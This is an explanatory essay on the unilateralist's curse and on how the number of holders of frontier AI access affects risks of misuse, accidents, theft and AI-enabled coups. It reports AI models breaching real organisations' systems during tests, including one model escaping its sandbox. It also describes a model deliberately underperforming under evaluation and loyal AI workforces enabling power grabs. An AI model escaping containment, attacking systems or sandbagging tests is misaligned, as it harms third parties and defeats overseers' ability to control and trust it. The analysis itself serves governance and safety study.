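# The unilateralist's curse and the number of actors holding frontier AI access

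## What does it mean to hold frontier AI access, and why does the number of holders matter?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some frontier models can do dangerous things, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, and people who work on AI governance disagree about how many organisations should have access to such models. One side draws on the unilateralist's curse, the idea from philosophy that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step alone, someone takes it too often. The other side has an older political worry, that too few people will hold too much power.

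Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws and has so far used it only internally. The developer can keep the model in-house, release it to everyone, or share it with five or fifty organisations that maintain important software, so that they can fix their flaws before an attacker finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced almost exactly this choice in April 2026. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave eleven outside partners and more than 40 other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Its competitor OpenAI has argued for broader distribution with graduated safeguards, according to Lawfare.

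Each additional organisation that holds a dangerous capability makes it more likely that one of them will do harm with it. But when fewer organisations hold it, one of them can more easily use it to seize power.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if anyone could download them, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed. A model that finds software flaws could plausibly pose both dangers, which makes it hard for its developer to decide whether to let people download it.

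### What a holder can hold

A holder is an organisation, state body or group that can direct a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. Holders can gain this ability in several ways, which differ in whether the holder can act alone and whether the developer can stop it.

| What the holder has | Can the holder act alone? | Can the developer cut it off? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes, with enough hardware | No |
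| Unrestricted use on the developer's servers | Yes, until somebody intervenes | Yes, unless the holder runs the developer |
| Monitored use through the developer's servers | Only as far as the safeguards allow | Yes, once it sees a reason to |
| The ability to train such a model | Yes | No |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's permission. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor usage, limit its rate, detect odd activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The new owner can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety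 training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Meta prohibited military use of its downloadable models, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to allegations that military users went ahead anyway. A developer also can't take back a public release. Hosting sites can remove a model, which stops many casual misusers, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a motivated misuser can still find a copy stored elsewhere.

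An actor that has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own premises takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, even with the model's weights rounded to save memory. The chips cost about $200,000, not counting servers, which is trivial for a state or a large firm but probably not for a lone criminal. A holder can rent chips instead, but then the cloud company can cut off access.

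Some customers are in nearly the same position as an owner of the weights, even when the weights have not been publicly released. Anthropic told a US appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed its models, it cannot see or technically control them and has no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon was accusing it of meddling in military operations. But the Pentagon runs the systems and was well placed to contradict a false account.

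Unrestricted use means running the model without its usual refusals and filters while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Developers' own staff often have this access. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes employees working with "helpful-only" versions that have few guardrails and using new models months before the public does. The developer can in principle end such access quickly, but much depends on who makes that decision for the developer. Forethought expects that a chief executive could demand unrestricted access without monitoring, and that employees would find it hard to refuse.

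Most other users have monitored access. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) described the general approach, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets others use it there under certain conditions. In the extreme case, users see nothing of the model's inner workings. The developer can also cap the number of queries so that nobody collects enough outputs to train an imitation. OpenAI said it preferred this approach because it is hard to predict what people will do with a model. If an application turns out to be harmful, the company can change the terms of access, which it could not do after a full release.

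A developer can cut off access to its models, and a government can prompt it to do so. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every customer, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls.

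However, a developer can only revoke access it knows about. In April 2026, a group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, partly through one member's work as a third-party contractor for Anthropic and partly by guessing where the company kept the model. According to Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg story, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access when the news came out.

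Whether a monitored user is a holder depends on the safeguards. Anthropic had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, with safeguards meant to prevent misuse, including for cyberattacks. As long as these work, those people can use the model without holding its dangerous capability. But Anthropic wrote that it suspects no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's restrictions. Some users may therefore be holders, and an outsider has no good way to tell how many.

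The remaining form of access is the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. Those that can don't need other developers' permission to use the result. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months. If forecasts like this are roughly right, the developer in the opening example can choose the number of holders for a year at most, after which the number depends on how many others train comparable models.

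### Fifty customers, five companies, five agencies

The "many" holders of a dangerous capability could be fifty customers of one company, five companies that each trained their own model, or five agencies of one government.

Each of the fifty customers can decide to misuse the model, as far as the company's safeguards allow, so up to fifty parties might do harm. But the company hosts the model and can withdraw it from all of them at once, which means none could rely on it in a conflict with the company.

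Five companies with their own models are closer to being five independent holders, because none of them can switch off another's model. But one government may have legal authority over all five, and they may all rent computers from the same supplier.

A careless official in any of the five agencies can cause damage, so when the risk is carelessness, there are at least five holders. When the risk is a seizure of power, there is only one holder if a head of government can give orders to all five agencies and expects them to obey. Whether the true number is one or five depends on whether any agency would refuse, which can't be determined from an organisation chart.

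A raw count of holders doesn't show how many are independent. An independent holder is one whose decision to misuse a capability, or to resist someone else's misuse, does not depend on another holder. A holder can meet only one of these conditions, as with the fifty customers, who are largely independent in misuse but dependent in resistance. Counting organisations also leaves out how access is distributed within each one. Forethought treats concentration between AI projects and concentration within a project as separate problems, and expects both to get worse. Within a project, it expects AI systems to take over the research work, so that fewer human staff need access to the best models and perhaps only senior leaders keep it.

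The word "concentrated" is similarly ambiguous. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates concentration of development (how few organisations build the leading models), of service provision (how few run them for others) and of control (how few decide what tasks the systems perform). The three can differ for the same model. Mythos Preview had one developer, participants could reach it through four services (Anthropic's own interface and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft), and roughly fifty organisations were deciding what to use it for. That arrangement could accurately be called extremely concentrated or fairly diffuse, depending on which sense is meant. Barnett judged in 2024 that development was becoming concentrated across the industry, that service provision was consolidating too, and that control remained spread over a large number of users.

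A commenter on Barnett's post objected that the three are not independent, because whoever dominates development or hosting can cut everyone else off once it matters. Control by users therefore lasts only as long as the host allows. Barnett replied that Amazon has final control over the servers it rents out but depends on customers' money, so it gives customers wide discretion over what they run. Contracts and law could add protection, much as they prevent a bank from simply keeping its depositors' money. Barnett argued that if a company did take control of all the AI systems it hosts without serious consequences for itself, this would show that observers had misjudged how concentrated control was, but the distinction itself would still hold.

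The reply seems right about definitions, but it looks less reassuring after June 2026, when a company that depends on its customers' money disabled two models for all of them because of a government order. The company was obeying the law under public protest, not grabbing control, but its customers were in the same position as if it had been. Barnett's idea of control can be split into two questions: who directs the model on an ordinary day, and who still can once the host or a government objects. Fifty organisations may direct it on an ordinary day when only one or two could still do so after an objection.

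Counting the holders of frontier AI access doesn't show who they are. The count is fifty whether they are maintainers of critical software or anonymous buyers. In *Asymmetry by Design*, Ee, Covino and colleagues (2025) base a strategy they call "differential access" on this difference between holders. As the risk from a cyber capability rises, the strategy moves from promoting access to managing it, and then to denying it by default, with defenders given priority at every level.

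### The dangers that the number may affect

People who argue about the number of holders often have different harms in mind. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A finer division is more useful here, because what to count depends on the risk.

A well-meaning holder can misjudge the effects of its actions. A security firm, for example, might publish a working attack because it wrongly believes that publicity will speed up repairs. The unilateralist's curse concerns this danger, and the relevant number is how many parties can take such a step without anyone else's consent.

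Misuse means any harmful use of a capability, short of a power grab, by a holder or by someone who got the capability through a holder. In **deliberate misuse**, the user wants the harm or doesn't mind it, as with extortion or sabotage of a power grid. Misuse also includes honest error. Careful vetting should reduce deliberate misuse a good deal, but it does much less to prevent honest error, since a trustworthy organisation can still be mistaken.

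A thief who copies the weights becomes a new holder whom nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues point out that the thief would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a developer, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The risk depends mostly on how many places store the weights and how many people have a way in. Adding fifty monitored customers gives an intruder more logins to exploit, as the contractor episode illustrates, but does not create more copies of the model.

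**Accidents caused by the AI itself.** A system may do damage that no human intended, including by escaping human control. Fifty holders of the same model are all exposed to its flaws, so one fault can make several of them fail together, which is known as common-cause failure. A company that hosts the model can repair the flaw for all of them at once, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot make anyone install the repair. Barnett drew the distinctions above with a version of this danger in mind, in which all powerful AI systems might in effect merge into one agent with one goal. Barnett argues that this is less plausible while many users steer the systems towards different ends. That argument assumes that users' instructions influence the systems' behaviour more than any flaw the systems share from training.

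A **power grab** is an illegitimate seizure of lasting control over a state or the world by a small group. Forethought is concerned with future systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. The worst case is exclusive access, in which one group has capabilities that nobody able to oppose it has. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher when a single project leads the field, but still serious when several companies have similar ability, because executives or senior officials could exploit their positions in any of them. The number that matters is how many groups could oppose an attempt with their own capabilities, and would still have those capabilities after the plotters had switched off every system they host.

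## Why does each additional holder raise the chance of harm?

Suppose five security firms each use a frontier model to find the same serious flaw in widely used software, and each has to decide whether to publish a working attack. Publishing might speed up a fix, or it might help criminals exploit the flaw before a fix is ready. All five firms want what is best for the public, but if one of them publishes, the attack becomes public even if the other four decide against it.

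Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that the unilateralist's curse arises even when nobody involved is selfish or biased. Their clearest historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, partly for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The hydrogen bomb is a closer parallel to AI. Until the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public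 scrutiny. Their decision was less clearly a mistake than Austin's.

### How the unilateralist's curse works

The model has $N$ actors, each able to take the same step alone. The step's true value to the common good, $V^*$, is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows $V^*$. Each actor's estimate equals $V^*$ plus an independent random error, and an actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero.

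Write $F(x)$ for the probability that an error is no larger than $x$. When $V^*$ is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead if its error is larger than $-V^*$. The chance that any given actor does so is

$$p = 1 - F(-V^*).$$

All $N$ actors hold back with probability $F(-V^*)^N$, so the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step is

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

Suppose the errors follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and $V^* = -1$, so the step does harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors. $F(1)$ is about 0.84, so a single actor wrongly takes the step 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. Underestimates of the step's value are as likely as overestimates, but they don't cancel out because an actor who holds back does not stop the others.

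The result depends on how bad the step is compared with the actors' uncertainty about it. At $V^* = -2$, at least one of five actors wrongly takes the step 11% of the time, and at least one of fifty does so 68% of the time. At $V^* = -3$, the figure for fifty actors is 6.5%. So the curse is weak for steps that nearly every informed person would recognise as terrible and strong for steps that reasonable people disagree about. It can also be strong when the potential harm is enormous, because $V^*$ is still $-1$ if the uncertainty is equally large. Decisions about releasing new AI capabilities may often involve both large potential harm and large uncertainty.

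Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that $P$ approaches 1 as $N$ grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the step's harm exceeds it. They also consider actors who lean towards pessimism, as a firm might if it feared being sued. Pessimism can offset the curse when there are few actors, but if large errors remain possible, adding enough actors will still outweigh it.

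The mathematics resembles that of the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, and each makes its own estimate of that value. Even if the average estimate is accurate, the highest is probably too high, and the company that made it wins, so the winner tends to overpay. The problem gets worse with more bidders. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic actor likewise determines the outcome for everyone, but it is trying to serve the common good rather than its own profit.

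With standard normal errors, the highest of four estimates is on average about 1 above the truth, and the highest of fifty is about 2.2 above it. The average of the fifty estimates is usually within about 0.15 of the truth. A larger group's average estimate is therefore more accurate, but if any member can act alone, the group is more likely to act on a large overestimate. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that explains why large groups of voters who are each right more often than not tend to reach the right verdict.

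The model of the curse assumes that one actor's step is enough and that its value doesn't depend on who takes it, so it doesn't fit every use of frontier AI. It fits well when an actor publishes a model's weights, an attack, or a way around a model's safeguards, because a second publication adds little to the first. It doesn't fit a hospital's decision to use a model on its own network, because the effects fall mostly on the hospital. The formula also covers only one decision. If five firms face ten separate decisions a year, all with $V^* = -2$, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 68%, the same as for fifty firms facing one decision.

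### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor becomes less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the excess harmful actions caused by the curse. The simplest way to do this is for the actors to talk to each other. If the five firms pooled their estimates and published only when the average was positive, they would publish the harmful attack ($V^* = -1$) about 1% of the time instead of 58%. But firms often can't talk, because they may not know who else has found the flaw, and asking around means revealing some of the information they are deciding whether to publish. People also continue to disagree after hearing the same facts.

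A firm that can't consult anyone can still require a higher estimate of publication's value before it publishes. Its decision makes a difference only if every other firm holds back, in which case the others probably thought less of publication than it did. So the firm should ask what publication is worth given that its own estimate is the highest of the group. Experienced auction bidders do something similar when they bid less than they think the item is worth.

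Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far the threshold for acting should rise with the number of actors, assuming the true values of possible steps vary around zero as much as the errors do. Two actors should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four actors only if it exceeds 1. In the earlier example, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that one of four actors takes the harmful step from 50% to 9%. But the four would also pass up a step with $V^* = +1$ about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen without the threshold. Each actor also has to know roughly how many others could act, which is hard with frontier models because nobody can say how many users have got past the safeguards.

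Actors can also keep their own opinions but defer to others when deciding whether to act. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, only half seriously, that the tallest actor could decide. With five actors, this lowers the risk from 58% to 16%, the same as for a single actor. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%, because the most optimistic actor then needs two others to agree. When a vote is impossible, each actor can try to imagine how one would go and follow that result.

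Scientists have made this kind of decision collectively at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. National laws can also replace individual decisions with a collective one within a country, but if countries decide separately, the outcome depends on the most optimistic country instead of the most optimistic scientist.

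It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those who can take the step excludes anyone who could have developed that ability but chose not to. In AI, that would exclude a company that judged a model too dangerous to train, while the company that trained it would have a vote. They also leave open whether everyone affected should have a say, and whether an actor that intends to ignore the result should take part.

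Giving every actor a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. If five actors each wrongly reject a good step 16% of the time, at least one of them will block it 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, though they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests more than honest differences about the common good. Anyone designing a quorum rule, which requires several holders to consent to an action, has to avoid both letting harmful actions through and blocking good ones.

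### Do people hold back by themselves?

The formula assumes that actors follow their first estimate, but sensible altruists might not. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains why, using the game theory of juries. Suppose several scientists have made a dangerous discovery, and each plans to publish it if their private impression is that publication would do good. A scientist with a favourable impression changes the outcome only if all the others stay silent, which under this plan means that all their impressions were unfavourable. The scientist should therefore conclude that publication is probably harmful, and stay silent too. But if everybody reasons like that, everybody stays silent whatever their impression, and silence no longer indicates what anyone thinks. The scientist should then trust the favourable impression and publish after all.

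One stable solution is for scientists with favourable impressions to publish only some of the time. The essay's example has fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time. If publication is as likely to be good as bad, and the two kinds of mistake are equally costly, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish about 15% of the time. A harmful discovery then gets out in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their impression. With more scientists the figure settles near 42%, so adding actors makes almost no difference. This limits the claim that harm must become nearly certain as the number of actors grows. But 43% is still high, and a majority vote would bring it below 2%.

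The remaining question is which kind of actor people resemble. The essay cites two studies that found fairly sophisticated behaviour in similar problems. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) found that individual jurors in experiments responded strategically to the unanimity rule, although theory predicted the group's verdicts less well. Hendricks and colleagues (2003) found that firms in US federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. Such bidders have money at stake and many auctions to learn from, whereas a developer deciding whether to release the first model of its kind has had far less practice.

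In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Some participants were elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges or AI researchers, who responded to imagined scenarios. Laypeople played games for money. Participants usually acted alone too often, because they went ahead when acting looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes chose not to act even when acting looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess of unilateral action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

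Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer simulation of one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B with equal probability, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member privately gets a hint that points to one of the boxes, with a stated reliability between 51% and 100%, and has to choose in advance how reliable a hint must be before acting on it. In the rule that Baldava fitted to the experimental data, when the prize is one cent, people in groups of three demand about 76% reliability, close to the best threshold of roughly 75%. People in groups of fifty demand only about 77%, although the best threshold is roughly 97%.

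That mistake makes a wrong choice much more likely. If all fifty members use a threshold of 77%, somebody insists on box B about 94% of the time when the prize is in A. A threshold of 97% reduces this to about 6%, and somebody still gets a strong enough hint to open B about 98% of the time when the prize is there. Large groups can be very cautious and still usually find the prize, but people don't seem to realise this.

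For frontier AI, these results suggest that the curse matters less among five developers who know they are being watched than among fifty or five hundred organisations that barely know of one another. The evidence is limited because the games used small stakes, the professionals answered hypothetical questions, and no participant stood to lose a market by waiting. Commercial pressure would probably make real companies quicker to act than the participants were.

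### The historical objection

Many people who are now admired acted alone against the judgement of their peers. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most of his colleagues with the same security clearance presumably thought the papers should stay secret. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, as the principle of conformity recommends, he would not have leaked the papers. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also discuss Galileo, who on their principle perhaps ought to have obeyed the Catholic Church and given up the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. They call this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation".

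In *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Hornbein defends acting alone with examples that include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who tried to get doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion, and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. On this view, the benefits of acting alone are far larger than the costs in most areas.

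Some of these examples don't fit the model. Slaveholders were not trying to serve the common good and making honest mistakes about it, so Tubman had no reason to defer to them. A commenter on Hornbein's essay makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg, arguing that the people who disagreed with them had different values or something to hide. Hornbein also names Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Petrov helped by not passing the warning on, so his case is weak support for bold action.

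Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also suggest including more people in the imagined vote, since many outside the Pentagon would probably have voted for Ellsberg's leak. Their main answer is that the curse could be real and still have done good on balance. If past societies were far too deferential for other reasons, a tendency towards lone action would have pushed them closer to the right amount of deference. They think deference in science has weakened since the Enlightenment and that the curse may now be more dangerous there. In the 2013 version, they add that centuries of lone scientific initiatives might amount to one large bet on science, which humanity may have been lucky to win.

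The reply about deference is logically persuasive, but it gives less practical guidance than it seems to. Whether an organisation needs more conformity depends on how much it already has, and Bostrom and colleagues concede in the earlier version that removing one bias while keeping the opposite one can make matters worse. They also worry about strengthening groups that are already powerful. A cartel of mafia bosses, for example, is less dangerous if each is inclined to leave whenever it suits him. Holders of frontier AI who habitually deferred to one another would be less likely to release something harmful by mistake, but also less likely to break with the group if several of them were planning something worse.

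Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters. Institutions already control the curse in many situations, sometimes without anyone having thought about it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the problem. Markets rely on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection: for small chances of extreme disaster, in poorly regulated areas and with new technologies. He expected future AI, though not the AI of 2016, to combine all three.

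Armstrong's drug example illustrates a difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights, two decisions that developers now face. Hosting still leaves some later stages of testing, while publishing leaves none. A developer that publishes therefore has much more reason to ask how many others hold similar weights and have decided not to publish them.

Hornbein also makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where caution is warranted, but adds that people in those areas widely understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". If dangerous AI capabilities are like weapons in this respect, most of the risk from additional holders comes from misuse, accident and theft, which need a different calculation.

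### Misuse, accidents and theft

The remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose (deliberation, a higher threshold for acting, and voluntary deference) work only on people who want to do the right thing and might be wrong about what it is. They don't restrain an extortionist with access to a frontier model or a thief who has copied the weights, because neither cares about the other holders' average estimate of the common good. They also don't prevent accidents that nobody decided to cause.

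For all these dangers the arithmetic is simpler. Let $p$ be the chance that a given holder is the source of serious harm in one year, whether the holder intends it, blunders or loses the model to a thief. If $n$ holders are equally risky and independent, the chance that at least one of them is the source of such harm is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, ten holders give a 9.6% chance of serious harm in a year, fifty give 39.5%, and a hundred give 63.4%. The 1% is only illustrative, and nobody has measured $p$ for frontier models. Doubling the time has the same effect as doubling the number of holders, so fifty holders over two years also give 63.4%.

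The first holder adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of at least one incident, the fiftieth adds about 0.6 points and the hundredth less than 0.4. Once fifty organisations have a capability, a few more hardly matter if the first serious harm would be so bad that later ones make no difference. For harms that can recur, such as extortion, the expected number of incidents per year is the better measure, and each new holder adds 0.01 to it, however many there already are.

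Reducing each holder's risk, $p$, can lower the total risk as much as reducing the number of holders, $n$. Fifty holders at 0.1% a year each carry about the same combined risk as five at 1% each, a little under 5% a year. Vetting, monitoring and the power to revoke access may therefore reduce the total risk more than a strict limit on numbers, provided that they cut each holder's risk tenfold. Vetting for good judgement helps more against the unilateralist's curse than vetting for honesty. If the errors in the earlier example were half as large, a single actor would take the harmful step 2% of the time instead of 16%.

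The right $p$ also depends on the kind of access a holder has. A single value would overstate the risk of theft from customers who use the model on the developer's servers, or understate the risk of theft from organisations with copies of the weights.

Holders also differ in how trustworthy they are, and a careful developer would presumably admit the safest first. If the first ten holders each carry a risk of 0.1% a year, the next forty 1% and the next fifty 3%, the total yearly risk is 1% with ten holders, 34% with fifty and 86% with a hundred. The eleventh holder adds about as much risk as the first ten combined. When all holders are equally risky, each new one adds slightly less risk than the one before, but when the safest are admitted first, each can add more if the individual risks rise fast enough. After a holder at 1%, for example, the next adds more if its own risk is above about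 1.01%. A safe record with the first ten members therefore does not show that a programme would be safe with a hundred.

The same is true of judgement. At $V^* = -1$, an actor whose errors are twice the standard size wrongly goes ahead 31% of the time. Sixteen actors with errors half the standard size together produce the same risk that at least one goes ahead. If a developer could tell them apart in advance, it would reduce the risk more by excluding one erratic organisation than by excluding a dozen careful ones.

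### When holders fail together

Both formulas assume independence, so they leave out common-cause failures, which can occur when holders run the same model, rent computers from the same supplier or rely on the same mistaken report.

Suppose half of each holder's 1% annual risk comes from a single common cause, such as a flaw in a model they all use. Each year, the common cause has a 0.5% chance of occurring and affecting every holder, and each holder has a separate 0.5% risk. With $n$ holders, the chance of no harm in a year is $0.995 \times 0.995^n$, so the chance of at least one harm is $1 - 0.995^{n+1}$.

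| Number of holders | Chance of any serious harm in a year, all risks independent | Chance if half of each holder's risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.7% |

For fifty holders, the common cause lowers the chance of any harm from nearly 40% to about 23%. The expected number of failures is still about one every two years in both columns, but the failures are more likely to happen together. If the risks are independent, the chance that all fifty holders fail in the same year is negligible. With the common cause, it is at least 1 in 200. A government may be able to handle one hospital network or one power company that has lost control of its systems, but if fifty failed at once, few organisations would be left to help them.

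Shared errors also weaken the unilateralist's curse. If half the variance in the five firms' errors comes from one source, such as a consultant's report they have all read, the chance that one of them wrongly publishes falls from 58% to about 41%. The shared report also makes a vote less useful, because the firms now have fewer than five independent opinions. Majority voting can't correct a mistake that every voter makes, though Bostrom and colleagues cite a finding that it tolerates some correlation between voters.

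Events in 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell separate failures from shared ones. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic announced its cases at the end of July, a week after OpenAI reported similar incidents (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had breached the live systems of three organisations (Moyo, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, 2026). Meta disclosed its cases in August and Google in September.

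*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, an outside testing company used by four developers, confirmed that the breaches at all four were part of one issue. A count of announcements would have shown four developers that had each lost control of a model. The test systems had a live internet connection, although the developers or testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the company had not configured its isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the mistake the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

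Irregular's account is probably true, because a testing company gains little by taking responsibility for embarrassing four clients. It may be incomplete, though, since Irregular has some reason to prefer one mistake, already fixed, to a longer list of problems, and developers have a reason to blame a supplier.

Constantin concludes from this that the episode shows more about how the developers managed a supplier than about what their models can do. That seems only half right, because an open internet connection wasn't enough to cause the breaches. They also required models that would attack a real system after being told it was part of an exercise, and models from four competing companies did so. The developers may well share this second cause too, since all of them train models to complete difficult tasks persistently.

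Other evidence supports this reading. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted against real people and organisations during its own tests. Moyo also describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irregular told CNBC that its own cases involved no such escape, so the Hugging Face case was probably a separate failure, and fixing Irregular's configuration would not have prevented it.

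These were accidents during testing, so they provide little evidence of how often a customer would misuse a model. But they show that four rival companies, with separately trained models, can fail through the same supplier within weeks of each other. One episode isn't enough to estimate how much of the total risk is shared, and the half in the table could be too high or too low. The shared portion may be considerable in testing, because few organisations can do this work. 凤凰网's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's story, quotes an industry executive who could name only a handful of them. If a fifth developer had hired Irregular that spring, it would probably have added little to the chance that some model got out, but it could well have increased the number of organisations breached.

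## When do more independent holders make a power grab harder?

Holders can also stop one another, which the formulas for misuse leave out because they count a holder only as a source of harm. This may be one of the best protections against a power grab. If a company were secretly preparing to overthrow a government, the people most able to notice and oppose it would probably be those with models as good as its own.

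Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument at length in Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. They have in mind AI far more capable than any system that existed in April 2025. They don't assume that such AI would reliably do what its controllers want. If the systems had hidden goals, a coup might still succeed at first, before the systems took power from the people who had used them.

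### Why plotters have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decrees and workers to keep the economy running, and all of them can refuse. Officials can also stall, as *Extreme power concentration* points out. The people closest to a dictator are especially dangerous to him. *Regime Fragility in the United States* (Armitage, 2026) cites data from the political scientist Milan Svolik in which two-thirds of dictators fell to their own insiders. Forethought argues that military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

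Coup plotters have never needed everyone's cooperation, though. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if they could keep other forces from intervening. A country could therefore be at risk long before it had automated its whole army.

AI could take over the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, and Forethought calls an AI workforce "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person or a small group. Such loyalty could arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a stand-off with a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear rule for when the two conflict, so the robots would carry out some illegal orders. Forethought expects a good deal of pressure for military AI to follow the law. But a head of state has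 legitimate authority over the army, and in a constitutional crisis it may be unclear which orders are legal.

Rozenshtein (2025) makes a similar point about the American presidency in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. Human limitations still constrained earlier presidents who expanded their powers, and Rozenshtein argues that AI removes those limitations.

The last step in the argument is exclusive access, because loyal machines would not be enough if the plotters' opponents had equally good ones. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, if the systems are by then as efficient as the human brain. A group with sole use of such a workforce could hack into an army's robots or secretly design and build its own weapons. It could also attempt an ordinary coup with far better advice than its opponents had. In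 the past, anyone building a private army had to hire many people over a long time, and some of them would have revealed the plan.

The group might also be able to hide its advantage. When Forethought wrote, no rule required a company to disclose what its internal-only models could do. A model loyal to the company's leaders could deliberately underperform when outsiders tested it.

### Secret loyalties

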